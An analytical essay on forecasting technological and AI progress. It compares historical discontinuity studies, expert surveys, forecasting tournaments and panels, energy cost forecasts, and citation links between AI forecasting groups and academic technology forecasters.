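Ten developments produced the 14 jumps in the last row: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a long-range German gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

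Some famous inventions produced no jump. Penicillin, for example, did not cause one in American deaths from syphilis. Neither of the two AI trends had a ten-year jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that labelled images much better than its predecessors, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although the team had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

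Twelve of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, or 32 per cent, had a large robust jump. The team picked trends that looked likely to jump, so this share is not the chance that an ordinary technology will have one. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound, though they could be too low for some trends because the team studied only part of their history.

Jumps were much more common in trends that measured one feature of a product than in trends that measured something close to its whole purpose. The sixteen trends of the first kind, such as the size of ships, had 73 of the 88 jumps. The six of the second kind, such as the amount of cotton cleaned in a day, had two jumps, neither of them large. Six trends are not many, but the difference makes sense, because a builder who cares about only one feature can push it to an extreme by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern*, for example,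 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years.

Other jumps occurred because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could affect the record. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Forecasters could have predicted this jump from the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not from earlier Atlantic crossing times.

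AI Impacts warns that its collection probably contains many minor errors. The collection dates the printing press to 1492, for example, which is about forty years too late. Errors of this size are unlikely to change the broad results, which depend much more on how the team measured a jump.

### Measuring a surprise in years

A jump measured in years is larger when the earlier trend was slower, and its size has no upper limit. In the example above, the rise from 600 to 800 would be a jump of 995 years if the past rate had been 0.2 units a year, and five years if it had been 20.

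The Eiffel Tower is a real example of how the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, a record that had barely risen since the pyramids, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time.

The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. With these rounded figures, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate if growth was exponential, and three million years if it was linear. AI Impacts puts it at about 7,000 years. These numbers add little to the clear fact that nuclear weapons were a break with the past.

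In less dramatic cases, whether there was a jump at all can depend on the assumed shape of the trend. AI Impacts found 17 jumps in the size of Royal Navy ships, nearly a fifth of all the jumps it found, by assuming linear or exponential growth. But the ships had grown faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola. With a hyperbolic trend, all 17 jumps vanish, and the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

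However, testing against a hyperbola limits how many years ahead of the trend a ship can be, whereas a slow trend sets no such limit. This hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern* was launched, so no ship of that date, however large, could have been much more than a decade ahead.

Another way to judge a surprise, based on Farmer and Lafond's error model, is to compare it with the technology's normal yearly volatility. To count as a ten-year jump, a one-year fall in cost must equal eleven years of ordinary progress, the one year expected plus ten more. The surprise is those ten extra years, so its size in standard deviations is ten times the yearly rate of improvement divided by the volatility. The table gives this figure for four of Farmer and Lafond's technologies.

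| Technology | Yearly improvement | Yearly volatility | One-year fall in cost that makes a ten-year jump | Surprise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, US | 0.02 | 0.17 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 67% | 6.7 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 99.6% | 21 |

If yearly changes follow a normal distribution, maize would have a fall large enough to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold about one year in eight, because harvests and prices vary so much. Aluminium would have one about once in 160 years, and transistors practically never. Ordinary good years can therefore meet the threshold in slow, erratic series, while even exceptional years fall short of it in fast ones.

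AI Impacts allowed for erratic series when it judged which jumps were robust, and this removed 68 of the 88 jumps. It also mostly used records, in which a good harvest counts only if it beats all earlier ones. But a judgement made by eye is harder for other researchers to check than a volatility, which they can recalculate. Estimating volatility requires regular data, though, and there are too few figures for pyramids and medieval books.

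Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme errors were more common in their hindcasts than a normal distribution would predict. Their records seem to contain few years of extreme change, while AI Impacts' trends contain many enormous jumps. Selection probably explains much of this difference, since Farmer and Lafond kept technologies whose costs had fallen fairly consistently, while AI Impacts looked for breakthroughs. The type of measure may also explain some of it, because a product's cost reflects everything that goes into it, whereas a bridge's span is a single feature.

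### Smaller jumps in electronic components

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026) avoids some of these problems by using far more data on much less famous products. It analyses about 1.74 million records of electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. "Punctuated equilibrium" is a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts.

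They tracked measures such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they found the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached, and they called the best such level so far the frontier. They counted an "advance" whenever the frontier improved by more than about 26 per cent from one year with data to the next.

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked closely at 29 measures that they had picked by hand. These had 63 episodes of advance, of which 49 (78 per cent) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year contributed 79 per cent of the progress on average. It would have contributed a third if progress had been steady.

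Rare advances occurring at random would produce even higher percentages than these, so the percentages alone are not strong evidence of sudden bursts. In a larger set of 204 measures, advances occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 per cent. Suppose that every measure had an 11 per cent chance of an advance each year, regardless of what had happened before, and that all advances were the same size with no progress in between. Then 89 per cent of episodes would last one year, and the first year would contribute an average of 89 per cent of the progress over three years. The method also creates steps, because the frontier stays flat until a product beats the old record. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they still need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

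Their forecasting test is more informative. They tried to predict which measures would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023, using only earlier data. Their simple model used four facts about a measure's history, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance. A larger model added 20 facts about the market, including the number of manufacturers near the frontier and how quickly their products were improving. If advances have visible causes in the market, the added facts should have improved the predictions.

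The larger model made worse forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by the chance that it would rank a case with an advance above a case without one. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average, and lower in 15 of the 19 test years. It was also overconfident. When it gave a probability between 30 and 40 per cent, an advance followed only 10 per cent of the time, about the average for all cases.

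Even the simple model was hardly useful. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.0980, where lower is better. Always forecasting 11 per cent would have scored 0.0975. This comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody in 2005 could have known that 11 per cent would be the right number, but the history of a measure still gave little help in forecasting its next advance.

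Limited data may explain some of the failure. The earliest forecasts relied on as few as 55 past cases, and the catalogues contain no prices or sales figures, which might show what buyers wanted next. The result does not prove that advances are unpredictable, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a crowded, fast-moving market as a sign of the next one.

### What to expect from AI

Neither study gives a probability that AI progress will jump. AI Impacts chose its trends because they had jumps, and M'Hamdi and Jeong studied parts whose makers may face quite different limits from those AI companies face. Together, the studies support the more modest conclusion that progress on a single measure is often uneven, and that past progress may give little warning of the next advance. AI forecasters should therefore allow for jumps with a wide margin of error instead of trying to predict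 when they will happen.

Jumps are probably more likely on narrow measures than on broad ones. A model's score on one kind of problem may jump when the model can first complete every step, much as aeroplanes suddenly took over the Atlantic record. An average over many kinds of work should change more smoothly, because the jumps will come at different times.

A jump may also be the start of faster progress. In AI Impacts' data, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The team noticed this pattern on a quick look and did not test it properly. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should reconsider the slope of the trend line as well as its height.

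Neither study's definition of a jump suits something that improves as fast as AI. At the rate METR reported in March 2025, the time horizon would double 17 times in ten years, so AI Impacts' threshold of ten years' progress would have required a sudden jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. Models beat METR's forecast by 13 months in November 2026, which was far short of that threshold. M'Hamdi and Jeong's threshold of 26 per cent is too low, since the time horizon would pass it about every ten weeks while staying on trend. Anyone who has to plan a year ahead can therefore take little reassurance from the fact that AI has had no "discontinuity" in AI Impacts' sense.

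## Expert judgment in both fields

When past records give little guidance, forecasters in both fields ask specialists what they expect. Collecting these forecasts in a structured way, by survey, panel or tournament, is called expert elicitation, and it can be used even for a technology with no history. Energy researchers use it for new designs, and AI groups use it for abilities that no machine yet has. To know how far to trust specialists' forecasts, researchers need to compare enough earlier ones with what happened, which they have now done for a few energy technologies and a few measures of AI.

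### A Delphi study of AI forecasting

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used RAND's Delphi method to decide what AI forecasters should work on. Their study later appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the academic field's own journal.

The organisers invited 32 experts, most of whom had worked on economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, each expert wrote answers to four open questions: whether AI forecasting could be a well-defined research topic, which questions deserved priority, which methods would answer them, and what researchers were neglecting. The organisers merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent the experts a summary for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 scored the suggested questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility,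 although many skipped some items.

The experts made no forecasts and did not revise their scores, so the study shows what forecasters thought of their methods but not how well a Delphi panel forecasts AI.

The experts rated how to check forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to make forecasts useful to decision-makers (4.54). The table shows how they rated some of the methods.

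| Method | Mean importance | Experts who scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 6 |
| Choosing clear things to forecast | 4.29 | 7 |
| Trend extrapolation | 4.07 | 6 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 7 |
| Expert elicitation in general | 3.38 | 5 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 |

With so few scores, small differences such as the gap between Delphi and tournaments could easily be due to chance. The preference for hybrids over tournaments is clearer, but practitioners seem to have been more willing than researchers to take part.

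Gruetzemacher and colleagues accepted that Nagy and colleagues had shown extrapolation to be effective for technologies in general, but said there was no evidence that this applied to AI. They still expected some older techniques to work for AI, especially the use of publication data to spot fast-growing research fields. Their first recommendation to newcomers was to review the existing literature.

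### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known forecasts by AI specialists come from the surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to everyone the team could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. The team offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to reply. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded.

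For each milestone, each respondent gave three dates, each with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for it barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but moved to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Another was the "full automation of labour", when machines can do the same for every occupation. That forecast moved from 2164 to 2116.

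Since an occupation consists of tasks, the forecast dates for tasks and occupations should be close together, but they are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have pictured more physical work when they read "occupation", or thought about when employers would adopt the machines. The form of the question also affected the forecast for machine intelligence, which was 17 years away when the team named a probability and asked for the date, and 34 years away when it named dates and asked for probabilities.

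This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the two surveys. But the shift is probably real, because the team used both forms in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts was for an earlier date than the combined 2022 forecast. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when the forecast events will happen.

Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The change was smaller partly because respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates could not move as far.

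Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, respondents expected solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take AI the longest. They gave AI an even chance of doing so within 27 years. Such a forecast leaves some chance of success much sooner, so no single result could show whether it was a good one. Judging the surveys properly would require scoring their forecasts across many tasks.

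### A tournament with scored answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament scored participants' forecasts for accuracy. The institute's analysis covers 169 people who took part between June and October 2022. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts, mainly on threats to humanity. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, participants argued with each other directly, over several months.

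By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI developments that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
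| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The four outcomes are closely related because the same better language models produced all of them, so the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500.

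On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

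Neither group's typical member was more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change assumption, but it did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that the questions suited these simple rules because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

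The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserve the most trust, but people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than people who did badly.

Judgment and extrapolation also gave very different forecasts of spending on AI. Hadshar and the institute's staff compared the tournament's forecasts with the figures in a model that Epoch AI built in 2023 to estimate when AI will transform the economy. Epoch AI extended past trends and expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 34 to 91 per cent a year. The superforecasters' range was 6 to 11 per cent and the experts' was 6 to 20 per cent. The ranges are not strictly comparable, since the tournament's figures run to 2050 and Epoch AI had newer research to draw on. But the superforecasters' median forecast for the largest run in 2024 was $35 million, which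 was less than the roughly $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for the largest run in 2023.

The model's median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's own figures, 2052 with the experts' figures for spending and algorithms, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The forecasters expected it much later than even these dates. The superforecasters' figures gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, they put the chance at about 4 per cent. They must have doubted the model's structure as well as its inputs.

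### A standing panel

A single tournament cannot show how experts respond to news, so in 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel is due to run for three years and surveys AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports the first three rounds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming it arrives, the experts' median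 date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The panel repeated a first-round question about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, rated on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most participants hardly changed their answers.

One short-term forecast from this round looked too low almost immediately. The institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

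The experts' median forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months, matching the long-run rate METR published in March 2025. By April 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was under three months. Extrapolating the 80 per cent horizon at that pace would have given a forecast of about 11 hours.

### The dispute over three scenarios

The panel's most quoted result came from its first round, for which the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance and the slow one 28 per cent.

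Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, write a song as good as a record label's, and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected AI to stall had no option that matched their view, and calling so much progress "slow" might have raised everyone's expectations.

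Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that the institute had asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy added that other survey questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and agreed that the report should say "best matching".

Murphy's reply answers the complaint that some outcomes had no place, but not the worry about anchoring. To test for anchoring, the institute would have to give different scenarios to different respondents, as Grace and colleagues did with their wordings. The scenario also combines abilities that may arrive years apart. METR's 27-hour time horizon in November 2026 suggests that AI may already have the programming ability, but in late 2025 forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect comparable household robots until 2032.

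Bouchard's other objection was about arithmetic. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. If a respondent is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "slow" and 70 per cent "moderate", the correct answer for "slow" is 30 per cent, even though the respondent sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. An expected share of the vote equals a probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous.

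Murphy at first defended the word "probability", partly because the institute can reward accuracy by comparing forecasts with the panel's later vote. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The word "probability" does fit the question about artificial general intelligence, which asks how likely it is that a majority will agree.

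### What economists expect from capable AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios to find out why people disagree about AI and the economy. They surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each respondent estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast the US economy, both unconditionally and assuming each scenario came true. The team could then separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about its economic effects.

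The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 per cent. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above the 2.0 per cent that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the long delays before earlier technologies affected growth.

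Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the economists expected growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. At that growth rate, an economy doubles in about 20 years, whereas the number of robots in Forethought's industrial explosion initially doubles in about one year. The two forecasts measure different things and start from different assumptions, but it is hard to see how both could be right about what robots would do.

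Most of the disagreement about the long run came from different views of the economic effects of capable AI, and less of it from different views of how fast AI will improve. Views also differed more within each group than between groups. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement. The study's forecasts can't be scored yet, because the earliest are for 2030.

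### Experts against formulas in energy

Academic researchers have compared experts' forecasts with those from Moore's and Wright's formulas. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, collected forecasts of energy costs from expert surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016. They also produced forecasts from past dates using four models, some based on time and others on the amount of equipment installed. They then compared the expert and model forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Only six technologies had enough data for the comparison.

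The models did better than the experts. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were usually closer. But both methods underestimated progress. In five of the six technologies, 2019 costs were lower than the central forecasts. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

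They also made 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, and the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. This looks like overconfidence, since narrow ranges had already failed in the 2019 test.

The team acknowledged limits to the comparison in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The forecasts reached at most ten years ahead, and the six technologies belong to one sector in one period, so their errors are not independent. The models also had an advantage over the experts, because the researchers chose models that other studies had already shown to work.

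Wind power experts have since revised their forecasts in the same direction. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier.

### Whether AI shows the same underestimation

The 2022 tournament and the panel's time-horizon forecast suggest that it does. But another group of forecasters came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people, many early in their AI careers, on their forecasts of the best results AI would reach by the end of 2025.

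| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

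Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The large miss was on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date.

These forecasters had a much easier job than those in the tournament. They were looking one year ahead instead of about three, and some answered after OpenAI had announced that its o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030, which is unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, but those who expected this to happen later were about as accurate on the benchmarks, so long-run optimism does not explain their accuracy.

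There are other reasons not to assume that the energy result applies to AI. Costs can keep falling for decades, but benchmark scores cannot pass 100 per cent, and as they approach that limit, forecasters who expect fast progress are more likely to guess too high, as they did on SWE-Bench Verified. The surprises also had different causes. Subsidies and growing markets made solar and wind power cheaper, while AI companies spent far more on training and found new ways to do it. Progress in one field could therefore slow while the other continued. The pattern does not hold for all energy technologies either, as the tournament's hydrogen forecasts show.

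Formulas have not been clearly better than experts at forecasting AI, either. METR's first trend for the time horizon turned out to be too low, and OpenAI's 2018 trend for training compute turned out to be much too high. An AI forecaster who raised every expert's estimate, or replaced it with a trend line, could make a new mistake in either direction.

Energy researchers have found a more promising use for experts. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, specialists are poor at forecasting the cost of a new technology but can reliably judge how complex its design is and how much it must be adapted to each site. In a 2024 study, Sievert and others asked for those judgments, then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar features. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the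 projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

This is the kind of hybrid that Gruetzemacher's experts rated highest. In an AI version, forecasters might ask specialists how easily a computer can score a task, or how much data exists for it, then look up how fast AI has improved at similar tasks. They would need measured rates of progress for many kinds of work, including work that nobody can score automatically, which has the fewest records.

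## Who cites whom

Reference lists roughly show how much two research communities use each other's work. The counts below come from five reference lists and one web post, read by hand. This small sample can show what a few prominent forecasters cite, but not how common such citations are in either field.

### What the AI groups cite

The sample from the AI groups consists of five well-known works. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), measured the growth of training compute. Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how the economy would change as AI took over more tasks, and its *AI in 2030* extends trends in compute and benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate programming and then AI research itself.

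The reference lists in the first four contain nothing by Wright, Nagy, Farmer, Lafond, Magee or Trancik, and no article from *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. The AI Futures Project's work is a web post that cites sources through hyperlinks and footnotes. Its main text compares half a dozen ways of forecasting AI without naming any of these academics.

| Work | Entries in the list | Entries by the six academics or from the journal | Closest sources on technology or forecasting |
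|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 174 | 0 | Gordon Moore's 1965 article on chips; a 2020 paper on deep learning's appetite for computing power |
| Kwa and colleagues | 52 | 0 | Earlier forecasts of AI progress |
| Epoch AI, *GATE* | 92 | 0 | The economics of growth |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 127 | 0 | A general handbook of forecasting from 2001 |
| AI Futures Project | No list | 0 in the comparison of methods | A survey of AI researchers; earlier forecasts based on the human brain |

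The count of zero out of 445 entries is less damning than it sounds. The compute paper cites most of its 174 entries because they introduced an AI model or help to estimate its compute. In the section on earlier research, Sevilla and colleagues discuss only ten sources, all about AI and four of them blog posts. The five zeros also reflect the citation habits of only three organisations, since three of the five works come from Epoch AI. Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho worked on both the compute paper and GATE.

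These organisations do cite academic research in other fields. Kwa and colleagues adapted their success curve from item response theory and cite two textbooks on it. Psychologists use the theory to estimate how hard test questions are and how able the people answering them are. Epoch AI built GATE on growth economics and cites Charles Jones, William Nordhaus and Bloom and colleagues' study of whether ideas are getting harder to find. Lafond also cites Nordhaus, but for his 2014 warning about experience curves, while Epoch AI cites his 2021 article on whether computing is about to make economic growth explode.

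The AI groups also cite each other often. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites AI Impacts' survey, METR's time-horizon paper, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and ten of Epoch AI's own publications. The AI Futures Project starts its forecast from METR's time horizon, takes revenue figures from Epoch AI and compares its approach with GATE.

AI forecasting groups also give their own account of where their methods came from. An academic technology forecaster would start with Wright's work on aeroplanes. Epoch AI starts with I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that machines would match people once computers were as powerful as the human brain. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the brain that handles sight. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, a prediction Epoch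 AI considers remarkably accurate. But according to the AI Futures Project, Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010 when he wrote in 1988, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

### What the academics cite

Lafond's 2025 review has 70 entries in its bibliography, and four of them are about AI.

| Entry | Subject | Connection with an AI forecasting group |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and others, 2024 | What AI researchers expect from AI | AI Impacts led the survey |
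| Schoenegger and others, 2024 | Language models as forecasters | Philip Tetlock of the Forecasting Research Institute is a co-author |
| Halawi and others, 2024 | Language models as forecasters | None apparent |
| Bengio and others, 2023 | An open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments | None apparent |

Only the survey contains forecasts of AI progress. Two of the other entries are instead about using AI to make forecasts. Lafond also cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which is older than Tetlock's institute. He cites nothing by Epoch AI or METR.

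METR's absence from Lafond's review means very little, because its time-horizon paper came out in March 2025 and the review was already circulating as a working paper by 21 April. Timing cannot explain the absence of Epoch AI, whose founders had published their compute paper three years earlier. But Lafond set out to bring together a decade of work at his own institute, and he or Farmer is an author of 14 of the 70 entries. So he had little reason to cover AI groups, and his review alone cannot represent the whole academic field.

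The survey by Grace and colleagues is the only work in Lafond's bibliography that also appears in any of the four AI reference lists. Epoch AI cites it in *AI in 2030*.

Researchers outside both communities sometimes draw on the AI groups. One example is *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025), by Jin, Ni and colleagues at a Chinese university and two Chinese research institutes. They describe the history of AI as a series of S-shaped curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm. They cite expert surveys, a model of 28 historical milestones, and a forecast by Pablo Villalobos and others of when developers will run out of training data. Several members of Villalobos's group also wrote the compute paper. Jin, Ni and colleagues complain of "a relative lack of work" on forecasting AI, although Epoch AI had by then published a great deal of it.

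Their paper also shows what a forecaster can miss by overlooking such work. Jin and colleagues used counts of famous AI systems and research papers to conclude that the current wave was moving fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. Those counts measure how active the field is. In November 2026, METR's time horizon, which measures what AI can do, was doubling about twice as fast as its long-run trend up to early 2025.

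### What the counts miss

Citation indexes would make a larger study possible, but they have serious gaps. RePEc, a free index of economics research, lists 25 different works cited in the working-paper version of Lafond's review. That is just over a third of the number in the published bibliography, and it includes none of the four works about AI.

RePEc's list also understates how much Lafond cites his own field. His bibliography has seven articles from *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, but RePEc lists only one of them. It omits even the 2018 paper on experience curves, which Lafond himself led. A low count from an index may therefore reflect missing entries more than the researcher's citation habits.

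Reference lists also miss links, because much of the AI groups' work appears on websites with hyperlinks instead of references. The most substantial use of academic technology forecasting by an AI group is in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, which takes experience curves from Nagy and colleagues. A citation index is unlikely to cover a rough research note on a website. The note was also outside the sample of five works, and including it would have changed the result from no links to one.

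Forum pages are even less likely to appear in an index. A short introduction to technological forecasting on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, describes Nagy's Performance Curve Database as "perhaps the most systematic attempt" to extrapolate from past data and notes that Nagy found similar exponential trends in many technologies. A newcomer could learn about the database from that page without having read any papers.

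A citation count also doesn't measure how much each citation matters. It would count one citation for Forethought's forecast, which depends heavily on numbers from Nagy and colleagues, and one for Sevilla and colleagues, who mention Moore's law only to note that compute grew at a similar pace before 2010.

### Why there are so few citations

The simplest explanation is that the two communities study different things, and for these two papers it is probably enough. Sevilla and colleagues wanted to know how much compute developers had used, so records of aluminium or beer prices would not have helped them. Kwa and colleagues had to measure an ability, and psychologists have more experience with that than people who study costs.

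It is less convincing for *AI in 2030*, which depends on a general claim about technology. In a footnote, Epoch AI explains that it expects exponential growth because many quantities in technology and the economy grow in proportion to their current size. It gives microchips as an example but cites no evidence. Farmer and Lafond's study of 53 technologies would have been an obvious source. A search might also have led Epoch AI to Way and colleagues, who think the costs of most technologies have hardly fallen.

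Readers also influence what forecasters cite. Epoch AI wrote GATE partly to explain AI to economists and partly to explain economics to people who work on AI, so it made sense to use a standard growth model and cite the economists behind it. Epoch also thanks two prominent economists, Chad Jones and Tyler Cowen, for their comments. Academic technology forecasters are a much smaller audience, and a policymaker or donor would not notice if they weren't cited. Brevity doesn't explain the omission, at least in *AI in 2030*, whose 127 references include several podcasts and a Wikipedia article.

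The speed of AI forecasting can explain why academics seldom cite the AI groups. The AI Futures Project published a model of AI timelines in April 2025 and replaced it that December with one that forecast the full automation of programming three to five years later than the first had. The April model could easily have been replaced before a journal article citing it appeared. Speed is a poor explanation for why the AI groups seldom cite academics. Nagy and colleagues' comparison of forecasting formulas had been in print for nine years when Sevilla and colleagues posted their paper.

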